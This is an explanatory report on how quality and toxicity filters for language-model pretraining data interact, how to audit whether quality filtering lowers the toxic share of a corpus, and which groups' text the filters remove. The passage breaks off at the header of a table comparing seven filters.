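# Quality filters for pretraining data: what they do to toxic text and to the safety of the trained model

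## How quality filters and toxicity filters score a page

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It learns to do this in a first stage of training, called pretraining, from an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. Developers select from these pages with quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that keep the pages most useful for training, usually those that resemble a chosen set of good examples. Many developers also run toxicity filters, which are word lists or classifiers that remove profane, insulting, threatening, hateful or sexually explicit pages. The two kinds of filter have separate purposes, but people often assume that removing low-quality pages also removes most of the abusive ones.

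Most web text used for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007 and yields about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) used it to build a well-known corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). They found that most of the raw text was menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates rather than natural language. Training on such text can make a model worse, possibly because few people want a model to produce text like it.

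*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports how much text from 96 snapshots remained after each stage of filtering. An adult-site blocklist, a language check and basic quality rules left 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates within each snapshot reduced that to 20 trillion, and further rules reduced it to 15 trillion. A developer can't keep removing text indefinitely, because a large model needs a lot of data and pretraining usually makes only one or a few passes over it.

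Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on worked examples and human feedback. This later training includes safety training, which teaches the model to avoid or refuse harmful output. Developers apply the filters before any of these stages, to select the text used in pretraining.

### Four kinds of quality filter

The simplest filters count surface features of the text, such as words and punctuation marks. Raffel and colleagues kept only lines that ended in terminal punctuation, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped any page containing a curly bracket, because these are common in code and rare in prose. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, describes rules that are still widely used. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with a mean word length of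 3 to 10 characters. It fails if more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, if more than 30% end in an ellipsis, or if it repeats the same words and phrases too much. It must also contain at least two stop words, which are very common words such as "the". *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that a page without them is probably boilerplate, gibberish or text in another language. Rules like these favour ordinary prose, regardless of its subject.

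A second approach scores a page by how closely it resembles text already chosen as good. In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites from other web pages. Such a classifier counts the words on a page, multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results, so a page scores well when its vocabulary is like that of an encyclopaedia or a book. Du and colleagues then sampled pages according to score instead of using a fixed cutoff, which let some low-scoring pages through. They intended this to guard against the classifier's systematic biases.

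Google used the same classifier for its later model PaLM, and Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used it in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the best-known experiment on how filters affect a model. Their scores run from 0 for high quality to 1 for low, the reverse of what one would expect, and they filtered at fixed thresholds. *Data Caricatures* (2025) includes a rebuilt PaLM filter, trained to distinguish 250,000 good examples from 250,000 Common Crawl pages. The good examples were split evenly among Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books and OpenWebText, an open imitation of a corpus of pages linked on Reddit.

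In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) changed the good examples used to train the classifier. They used fastText, a fast tool that represents a page by its words and word pairs, and trained it on roughly 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages. The other half, the good examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of requests paired with answers, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations. As a result, text that reads like a helpful answer scores well. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of pages because keeping 15% or 20% produced weaker models. The trained model scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tasks with the new examples, up from 37.5 with a more conventional mix of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books.

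For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used ratings instead of good examples. They asked a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not simply favour technical abstracts. Running such a large model over the whole corpus would take far too much computing power, so they trained a small regression model to imitate the ratings and used that. They kept pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Pages on education and history made up a larger share of the filtered data than of the original, while pages on entertainment, business and travel made up a smaller share.

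Both keep rates apply to the text left after earlier rules and deduplication, so the share of the raw crawl that survives is much smaller. The developers chose their designs by comparing benchmark scores. They did not consider toxicity when choosing examples or thresholds, and Li and colleagues list safety among the directions they left for later work.

"Quality" here means whatever the score measures, and even researchers who study the scores are unsure what that is. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an analysis of classifier-based filtering, reports that filtered data improves a model on downstream tasks without necessarily making it better at predicting the texts the classifier was given as good examples. It attributes this to the classifier in effect filtering the good examples too, favouring some of them over others. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a page is like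 Wikipedia beyond surface features, and even weaker evidence that the page is inoffensive.

### Three kinds of toxicity filter

C4's filter removes any page that contains even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The list includes plain words such as "sex". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that it was originally created to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. They grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

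The corpus sizes that Dodge and colleagues give show that the list removed about 8% of pages but 21% of tokens. The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long on average as those it left, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The list also misses hateful text that avoids the listed words, for example through innuendo. Dodge and colleagues advise against using such lists at all.

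The Perspective API is the most widely used toxicity classifier in research. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service that scores text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The classifier was trained on online comments that human annotators had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that works on characters instead of whole words, and reports that it beat strong baselines on tests that included covert toxicity and disguised spellings.

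Perspective API beat the baselines but still performs poorly on some kinds of text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and catalogs its failures. The service systematically misses implicit hate, which depends on background knowledge. It also wrongly flags counterspeech (replies that quote or rebut abuse) and slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

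The service also scores each piece of text alone, so it can misjudge remarks that depend on context. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a programmer who writes about some faulty experiments and adds "They should all be killed". A classifier would probably label that remark toxic if it scored it without the previous sentence, which makes clear that the remark is harmless.

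Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of an input, roughly 80 words, so a developer who submits a whole web page gets a score for only its opening. The score does not measure how severe a text is or how many annotators would object to it, and Jigsaw's guidance allows filtering thresholds anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Two teams could therefore both follow the guidance and report quite different toxic shares (the fraction of a corpus that a stated measure flags) for the same corpus.

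Results also change over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which researchers will no longer be able to use it to rescore text.

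Finally, a developer can train its own classifier on the comment collections that Jigsaw released for public competitions. This classifier runs on the developer's own machines, stays the same from year to year, and can score every part of a page. But it is trained on comments, and web pages are often nothing like comments. It also learns the annotators' habits. Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity labels in this field usually derive from Perspective's annotation scheme, so agreement between the classifier and Perspective mainly shows that both follow that scheme, and both may make the same mistakes.

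### Where the two scores come apart

The first of three invented example pages is spam that repeats an insult, an obscenity and a link to a pill shop forty times. The repetition rule removes it, and no classifier that looks for encyclopaedia articles, helpful answers or school lessons would score it well either. The word list and Perspective also catch it. People who assume that quality filtering removes toxic text are probably thinking of pages like this.

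A chapter from a well-edited novel that opens with an explicit sex scene passes the rules because its prose is fluent and correctly punctuated. The GLaM/PaLM classifier should score it highly, since the classifier's good examples include books. The word list removes the chapter, and Perspective most likely flags it. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers might well reject it too, because a novel neither answers a question nor teaches a lesson, and they would be just as likely to reject a chapter without sex.

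The last page is an essay that argues, in measured tones and with footnotes, that one race is less intelligent than the others. It passes every rule. Its vocabulary is close to an encyclopaedia's, and because it explains things at length, it may also do well with DCLM's classifier. FineWeb-Edu's score is harder to predict. A large language model rating the essay for use in schools might well give it a low score, but the filtering is done by a small model trained to imitate such ratings, and its training data probably included few essays like this one. The essay contains no blocklisted word, and Perspective is weak at detecting implicit hate. Many readers would find this page the worst of the three, but it has a good chance of passing both kinds of filter.

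### The assumption and how to test it

A filter that keeps a tenth of all pages will discard most toxic pages even if it treats them no differently from other pages. The claim to test is therefore that toxic pages survive at a lower rate than other pages, which would reduce the toxic share of the corpus.

Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity and quality were "not well-aligned" in the two corpora they examined, though they call it reasonable to expect toxic text to be low in quality. Other work gives some support for that expectation. Raffel and colleagues listed offensive language, along with placeholder text and source code, as content unlikely to help with their tasks. Du and colleagues put comment and forum pages at the low end of their quality range, and Perspective was trained to detect toxicity using online comments. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu are generally worse at predicting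 text from 4chan and Gab, two sites notorious for abuse, than models trained on the unfiltered FineWeb, which hints that the educational filter removes some pages of that sort.

A developer presumably cares about the corpus because of the model trained on it, so the assumption also needs to be tested on the model. The two relevant measures are toxic generation and toxicity recognition. Toxic generation is how often a model's continuations are scored as toxic. Longpre and colleagues measured it by giving models prompts designed to draw out toxic or biased text about gender, race and religion, and calculating the fraction of continuations that got a high score from Perspective. This count would often miss a politely racist continuation, for the same reason that the filter misses the essay. Toxicity recognition, which they call toxicity identification, is how well a model classifies text as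 toxic or not. To measure this, they trained each model a little further on labelled examples from three collections of hateful and offensive text, then tested it on examples it had not seen.

A developer may well want a model that scores low on toxic generation and high on toxicity recognition. A writing assistant should not produce slurs, but large platforms rely on automatic systems to find abuse in users' posts, and a language model is a natural starting point for building one. Rauh and colleagues observe that knowledge of harmful language may be critical to such a classifier's performance. However, a model could learn to generate and recognize toxic text from the same pages, in which case a filter that removes those pages would reduce both abilities.

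## Measuring how much toxic text a quality filter removes

An auditor needs pages from before the quality filter to measure whether it removes toxic pages at a higher rate than other pages, because the filtered corpus contains no record of what the filter removed.

### Running the audit

The auditor draws a random sample of pages from the corpus just before the quality filter runs. If the developer first removes duplicates and foreign-language pages, the sample should come from what remains, so that any change is due to the quality filter alone. The auditor then runs the filter on the sample, records which pages it keeps, and scores every page with a toxicity measure such as Perspective. Pages that score above a threshold chosen in advance count as toxic, and the rest count as non-toxic. This sorts the pages into four groups: toxic and kept, toxic and discarded, non-toxic and kept, and non-toxic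 and discarded.

The keep rate of toxic pages is the number of toxic survivors divided by the number of toxic pages in the sample. The overall keep rate is the number of all survivors divided by the number of all pages. Together they determine what happens to the toxic share:

**toxic share after filtering = toxic share before × keep rate of toxic pages ÷ overall keep rate**

A sample of *N* pages with toxic share *s* contains *sN* toxic pages. If a filter keeps a fraction *k* of all pages and a fraction *t* of the toxic ones, the filtered sample has *kN* pages, of which *tsN* are toxic. Its toxic share is therefore *tsN*/*kN* = *s* × *t*/*k*, which is lower than *s* if *t* is smaller than *k* and higher if *t* is larger.

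Suppose 4% of 100,000 pages are toxic, and a filter keeps 10% of all the pages, making it about as strict as the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters.

| | Before filtering | After, if 2% of toxic pages survive | After, if 12% of toxic pages survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages | 4,000 | 80 | 480 |
| Other pages | 96,000 | 9,920 | 9,520 |
| All pages | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Toxic share | 4.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |

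If 12% of toxic pages survive, the filter has removed 3,520 of the 4,000, or 88%. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure even though a page picked at random from the filtered corpus would be more likely to be toxic than one from the original.

The share matters more than the count because developers usually decide in advance how many tokens to train on, based on the computing power they can afford. Longpre and colleagues, for instance, list one training length for all their larger models, which works out to about 185 billion tokens. If toxic pages are of average length, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens of the unfiltered text would process 40 billion toxic tokens, while one trained on 1 trillion tokens of the filtered text with the 4.8% share would process 48 billion. The developer replaces the discarded pages by using more of the crawl or repeating the surviving pages. The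 count would be the better guide only if a developer trained exactly once on whatever text the filter left.

Under this formula, a filter can multiply the toxic share by at most 1/*k*, which happens if every toxic page survives. A filter that keeps 90% of pages can therefore raise the share by at most a ninth, while one that keeps 10% could in principle raise it tenfold. The quality filters that Longpre and colleagues applied to C4 kept between 46% and 91% of the text, so the newer, stricter classifiers could raise the share far more. They must also be much better at spotting toxic pages to lower it. To halve the share, a filter that keeps 10% of all pages must let through no more than 5% of the toxic ones.

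The sample has to be large because toxic pages are rare. A sample of 100,000 pages with 4,000 toxic ones gives a margin of error of about one percentage point on a toxic keep rate near 10%, which is enough to tell 12% from 10%. A sample of 1,000 pages would contain only about 40 toxic ones, so the margin would be around nine points, and the auditor could not tell a filter that lowers the toxic share of the corpus from one that raises it.

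Finally, people have to read some of the pages to check the classifiers. Longpre and colleagues stress that they have no ground truth, and that by "toxic" and "quality" they mean only that a document triggered a classifier. The readers should see pages from all four groups, because a classifier may make different mistakes on kept and discarded pages, and they should not know which group a page came from.

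Suppose that 12% of flagged pages survive, as in the last column of the table, and that the readers find half of the 480 survivors to be news stories that merely quote abuse, leaving 240 toxic pages. Suppose also that 90% of the 3,520 flagged pages that the filter discarded, or 3,168, are toxic. The sample then had 3,408 toxic pages before filtering, and 7% of them survived, which is below the overall keep rate of 10%. The filter cut the toxic share from 3.4% to 2.4%, although according to the uncorrected scores, it rose. The readers also need to check pages that the classifier did not flag, since toxic pages that it missed could move the result back toward an increase.

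### Rule-based filters

Some evidence on rule-based filters comes from Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label every page according to a long prompt. A page counts as toxic if it promotes or commits a harm, and as topical if it only discusses one, as a news report on a riot or a clinic's page about eating disorders would. These are the percentages of pages they found:

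| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm (misinformation, bias) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic: total | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical: total | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

FineWeb is heavily filtered, but its toxic share is almost the same as the raw crawl's. C4's toxic share is about half the raw crawl's. In both corpora, the large drop is in sexual pages, which C4's word list and FineWeb's adult-site blocklist were meant to remove. Neither the word list nor the blocklist is a quality filter. Hateful and violent text is slightly more common in the two filtered corpora than in the raw crawl, and ideological harm is two to three times as common.

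The rise in topical pages shows that a filter can increase the share of one kind of page without selecting for it. Mendu and colleagues report that shopping sites make up more of Common Crawl than of C4 and FineWeb, whose quality filters remove them, and that news, health and law pages make up more of the filtered corpora. Shopping pages are mostly harmless, but removing them lowers the overall keep rate in the formula, which raises the share of every kind of page that survives better than average. An article with full sentences and proper punctuation tends to pass the filter whether it reports on a conspiracy theory or promotes it.

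This comparison can't isolate the effect of the quality rules, because the three samples were drawn separately, C4 comes from a single snapshot and FineWeb from 96, and both developers also removed duplicates. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of the keep rates in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They ran raw Common Crawl pages through rebuilt versions of the two pipelines and found that 33.2% of the English pages survived FineWeb's and 46.8% survived C4's.

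Rearranged, the formula gives the keep rate of toxic pages as the overall keep rate times the toxic share after filtering, divided by the toxic share before. The result is about 32% for FineWeb, almost the same as for all pages, and about 24% for C4, half of C4's overall rate. For FineWeb, the estimated keep rate is about 14% for sexual pages and nearly 60% for pages on self-harm. These estimates are unreliable because they combine different crawls and use percentages rounded to one decimal place, but they suggest that the FineWeb rules don't remove toxic pages of every kind at close to the rate people assume.

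The labels are not fully reliable either. Mendu and colleagues tested the prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand, with good agreement. Of the pages flagged as toxic using the prompt, 87% were also labelled toxic by the experts (precision), and these flags covered 79% of the pages the experts labelled toxic (recall). For hate and violence, precision was only 73% and recall only 61%. For self-inflicted harm, the category in which FineWeb looks worst, precision was 59%, so around two in five of those flags were wrong. The test pages were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so error rates on ordinary web pages may differ.

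Mendu and colleagues attribute the prompt's weakness on hate and violence to pages that report a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. FineWeb has more news than the raw crawl and three times as many topical pages, so the prompt probably mislabels more of its pages as toxic. Some of the toxic text that seems to survive in FineWeb may therefore be journalism. It's hard to tell how much without hand-checking pages from each corpus separately.

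The result also depends on what counts as toxic. Most toxicity filters do not cover misinformation or tips on extreme dieting. The hate and sexual categories alone add up to 2.4% for Common Crawl, 0.8% for C4 and 1.2% for FineWeb. By that narrower measure, FineWeb has half the toxic share of the raw crawl, entirely because a smaller share of its pages are sexual.

### Filters that look for books and encyclopaedias

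Longpre and colleagues measured quality and toxicity on the same documents, which is much closer to a proper audit. They used the GLaM/PaLM classifier to score quality and Perspective to score toxicity in a version of C4 without the word-list filter and in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 sources, including web pages, books, computer code, court filings and research papers.

In their analysis, documents with high toxicity had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity, but low-quality and high-quality documents differed little in profanity, toxicity or sexual content. Both results can hold because toxic documents are a minority. For example, if 4% of documents are toxic and a filter keeps half of all documents but 60% of the toxic ones, the toxic share is 4.8% among the kept documents and 3.2% among the discarded ones. The two groups then differ little in average toxicity,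 even though the filter favors toxic documents.

Neither result fits the idea that quality filtering makes a corpus less toxic, which would require low-quality documents to be noticeably more toxic. The results make a large reduction unlikely for this classifier, but they don't show how much the toxic share changes at any particular threshold, because Longpre and colleagues report averages rather than the share of documents kept. A few thousand novels with very high quality scores could raise the average for toxic documents even if most abusive forum threads fell below the threshold.

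Books probably explain the pattern, because they stood out among the Pile's sources for profane, toxic and sexual content and also had high quality scores. Longpre and colleagues point out that books are well edited but contain strong language and erotic subjects. The high scores are partly circular, because books were among the classifier's examples of good text. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) flagged 18% of their samples from BookCorpus2, one of the Pile's book sources, which collects works by unpublished authors.

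Wikipedia articles, the classifier's other main example of good writing, had by contrast three times the average quality score of the Pile and half the average profanity. Whether such a filter raises or lowers the toxic share of web text therefore depends on whether the pages it keeps are more like encyclopaedia entries or fiction, and on what it removes. Biomedical papers, academic papers and code all scored low on predicted quality, and few of them can contain much abuse. Discarding them raises the toxic share of the remaining text, just as FineWeb's rules do by discarding shopping pages.

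People can also act as the quality filter. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit posts with enough upvotes, reasoning that links people liked probably led to something worth reading. OpenWebText copies that method. In the Pile, only Wikipedia and books scored higher for quality than its version of OpenWebText. Longpre and colleagues report that web and book data have the highest concentrations of text that Perspective predicts to be toxic.

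Gehman and colleagues (2020), who introduced the RealToxicityPrompts test set, found that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents were toxic by Perspective's score. Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, give 0.6% for C4. C4's developers had already filtered their corpus with a word list and OpenAI had not done the same to GPT-2's, so the list must account for some of the sevenfold gap. Selecting GPT-2's pages by upvotes may also have favored toxic text, since people upvote outrage and crude jokes along with good journalism. It is safer to conclude only that choosing pages people like does not produce a corpus as clean as one filtered with a word list.

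### The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers

The classifiers used to build DCLM-Baseline (Li and colleagues' corpus) and FineWeb-Edu matter most for current practice, but there is the least evidence about them. Mendu and colleagues labelled FineWeb but not its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. Zhang and colleagues found that 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl score above the DCLM classifier's cutoff. This gives the overall keep rate for the formula, but not the keep rate of toxic pages.

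These classifiers may do better than the older kind, because pornography and forum abuse resemble neither helpful explanations nor school lessons. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu are poor at predicting text from 4chan and Gab, as mentioned earlier, which also suggests this. But a page can explain something vile, and these classifiers may keep it. The little direct evidence on how the FineWeb-Edu classifier treats harm is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues found that it gives harmful answers and the refusals those answers replaced almost the same score, 0.93 and 0.95 on its scale of 0 to 5.

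The data for a proper measurement may already be public. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to assign safety scores to the same sample of FineWeb pages that Penedo and colleagues used to train the educational classifier. Most pages scored 0, which means they suit every audience, including children. Pages scored 1 for mild profanity such as "damn", 2 for unqualified medical or legal advice, 3 for stereotypes or non-graphic sexual content, 4 for strong profanity, slurs or conspiracy theories, and 5 for hate speech or violent threats.

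These pages therefore have an educational score from one language model and a safety score from another. A table of the two scores would show what fraction of the pages with a safety score of 4 or 5 also has an educational score of 3 or more. The main text of *Safety Pretraining* gives the distribution of the safety scores but does not cross them with the educational ones. Locus Lab's *safety_data*, a public release from the same group, includes a file of FineWeb pages alongside files from 4chan and from two collections of toxic comments and statements. If the FineWeb file contains the safety scores, anyone could produce the missing table by running the educational classifier on it. This would be better than reusing the original educational ratings, because the filter uses the small classifier, whose scores sometimes differ from those of the large model it imitates.

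Some unsafe pages get through the educational filter. Maini and colleagues applied their own safety classifier to FineWeb-Edu, then reviewed examples from the whole range of scores to work out how to rewrite the troubling ones. Their published example is an image gallery page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The page is disturbing, but it does not insult or threaten anyone, and it would be suitable for teaching history. The presence of such pages does not show whether they make up a larger or smaller share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb.

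Errors in the safety scores would also carry over into a cross-tabulation. When Maini and colleagues tried smaller language models as raters, one gave a 4 to a page about motorized sunglasses, for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, for "illegal activity". GPT-4o judged both pages safe. Educational filters keep worksheets and student engineering projects, so an auditor who relied on such a rater would wrongly count many pages in the filtered corpus as unsafe.

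Maini and colleagues rate text with both a language model and a smaller classifier, and use the higher of the two scores as the final score in training. This makes sense for a developer who wants to let nothing harmful through and can spare some harmless pages. It is less suitable for an auditor, who needs the errors in both directions to be small or at least known. An auditor would do better to keep the two scores separate and check where they disagree.

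### How an audit can mislead

The measured toxic share of a corpus depends heavily on the threshold. Longpre and colleagues report how much of C4 remained after they removed documents above various Perspective scores. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives a flagged share of about 5% at a threshold of 0.9, 24% at 0.5, and 39% at 0.3. Jigsaw's guidance allows all three thresholds. An auditor who tries several and reports only one can make the same filter look good or bad, so auditors should fix the threshold before anyone sees the results.

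The figure of 24% also looks far too high next to the 0.6% that Welbl and colleagues report for C4, or the 2.1% from Mendu and colleagues. It is higher partly because Longpre and colleagues put back the pages that the word list had removed, and probably also because their percentages measure the amount of text rather than the number of pages. They found that the word list removes 21% of C4, which matches the share of tokens it removed in Dodge and colleagues' figures, where it removed only 8% of pages. Toxic documents in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as the average document. If that ratio holds at the 0.5 threshold, 24% of the text corresponds to roughly 10% of the pages. The remaining gap may come from differences in how much of each page the researchers scored.

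An audit therefore has to state whether it counts pages or tokens, and tokens are the more relevant unit for training. In the worked example, if the toxic pages were 2.5 times as long as the average page, 4% of the pages would hold 10% of the tokens. The formula works equally well with tokens, as long as every term is measured in tokens.

When an auditor scores pages in pieces, longer pages are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Mendu and colleagues cut their test pages into chunks of 500 characters, scored each chunk with Perspective, and gave each page the score of its worst chunk. Maini and colleagues do the same with their classifier. This avoids judging a page by its opening, but it gives a long page many more chances to be flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless chunk in every thousand and its errors are independent, a harmless article of 20 chunks has a 2% chance of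 being flagged, while a harmless short novel of 500 chunks has a 39% chance.

Quality filters tend to keep longer documents. In C4, documents with high quality scores were about 1.3 times as long as the average. If the auditor scores each page by its worst chunk, longer pages are more likely to be flagged, so the flagged share can rise after filtering even if the text is no more abusive per sentence. Document length could also explain some of the link between quality and toxicity in Longpre and colleagues' analysis, where toxic documents were much longer than average. Averaging the chunk scores doesn't solve the problem, because a single paragraph of slurs barely changes the average for a long, otherwise polite page. Counting flagged chunks as a fraction of all chunks works better, as does comparing kept and discarded pages of similar length.

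Even the ranking of corpora by toxicity depends on the tool. The word list removes 29% of the Pile and 21% of C4, while Perspective at a threshold of 0.5 removes 19% of the Pile and 24% of C4. The Pile has many books, medical papers and court records, and long texts like these can easily contain a listed word without being abusive. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al., 2023), an inventory of several large corpora, found similar disagreement between word lists and classifiers. The comparison is least informative when a developer has already used the measuring tool as a filter, as with C4, which contains no text that its own word list would flag.

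The date of a page can also be confounded with its quality. Longpre and colleagues rebuilt C4 from crawls of 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and found that the later versions scored slightly lower on toxicity and lower on quality. A quality filter applied to a mixture of years would therefore favour older pages, and the toxic share might rise a little for that reason alone. An auditor can test for this by calculating keep rates separately for each year's crawl. If the filter keeps toxic pages at no higher a rate than other pages within any year, the rise comes from the filter changing the mixture of years.

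## Checking whose text is removed as well

Most pages a filter discards are harmless, because most pages are. An auditor who has sorted a sample by toxicity and by whether the filter kept each page can also check which groups' harmless pages it discards. Toxicity filters tend to flag words and names that often appear in abuse, while quality filters favor the style and subjects of the text they were given as good examples. Either tendency can remove more harmless text by or about some groups than others.

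### Toxicity filters, identity terms and dialect

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list. They searched for 22 kinds of identity mention, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found that pages mentioning a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. They read a sample of 50 pages that mention "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

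They also sorted pages by dialect, using a statistical model that earlier researchers had built from 60 million tweets and census data. The word list removed 42% of the pages that the model labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. Reclaimed slurs probably explain some of the gap. The list includes a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without giving offense, and the filter removes pages containing it no matter who wrote them.

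The dialect labels are unreliable, though. In *Data Caricatures*, which used the same model, three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics checked a sample of the labels. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Such pages may well contain blocked words, so the 42% figure could overstate how much real African American English the blocklist removed. The page counts in *Data Caricatures* imply a similar loss of 37%, but they depend on the same labels.

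Toxicity classifiers have a related problem that comes from their training data. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, draw on earlier studies to describe two causes. Annotators who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Because a lot of abuse targets minority groups, their names also appear unusually often in comments labelled toxic. A classifier can then reduce its training error by treating the name itself as a sign of toxicity, which is probably why Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

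### Quality filters and the style of their examples

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed test of a quality filter. The researchers rebuilt the filter used for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) from its published description. It is a linear classifier that distinguishes Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from random Common Crawl pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, whose locations they could match to census data.

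Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. In a regression on 968 schools, each of these factors had a modest effect when the others were held fixed. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the average score rose by one percentage point with each of the following: a doubling of home values, a quadrupling of school size, a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, or a 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population.

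Suppose one school has 250 students and is in an entirely rural county, where 15% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. Another has 2,000 students and is in an entirely urban county, where 60% have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. With these effects combined, the regression predicts a score about 14 points higher for the second school's newspaper. But the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural newspapers score well.

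Better-funded schools may simply publish better articles, and Gururangan and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no independent grades for the articles. However, when they ran the filter on 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. The filter also scored articles from factually unreliable news outlets about as highly as those from reliable ones.

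Subject and style had larger effects. Among student opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower, which puts students who write about their own lives at a disadvantage. The study measured scores, not how many articles a developer would have lost.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured removal directly on a far broader sample of 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They identified the owners' occupations, interests and locations from those pages and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. Nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organizations' pages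 and 25.9% of individuals'.

Topic again mattered a lot. When Lucy and colleagues removed the 10% of pages that a Wikipedia-based classifier scored lowest, they lost about 20% of the pages by people who described themselves as "momma" or as dental assistants. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters. Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender, because few people state either on such pages.

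*Data Caricatures* tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages labelled as African American or White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a formal reference corpus doesn't always disadvantage African American English.

The educational classifier looks much worse. *Data Caricatures* reports that about 0.03% of pages in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu are in African American English. By the audit formula, the classifier keeps these pages at about a thirtieth of the rate for all pages. Many of them are song lyrics and social media posts, which would score low for educational value in any dialect, so this gap doesn't show that the classifier penalizes the dialect.

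### Seven filters on the same text

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted their methods of removing harmful text into eight types. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, describe no such method, and few developers release their filtering code. Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters, some public and some rebuilt, on Common Crawl pages from August 2024.

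They looked for sentences that mention people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. They divided the people by gender and by whether they had Western or "post-colonial" origins, a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. These are the percentages of mentions that each filter removed:

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
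|---|---|---|---|---|
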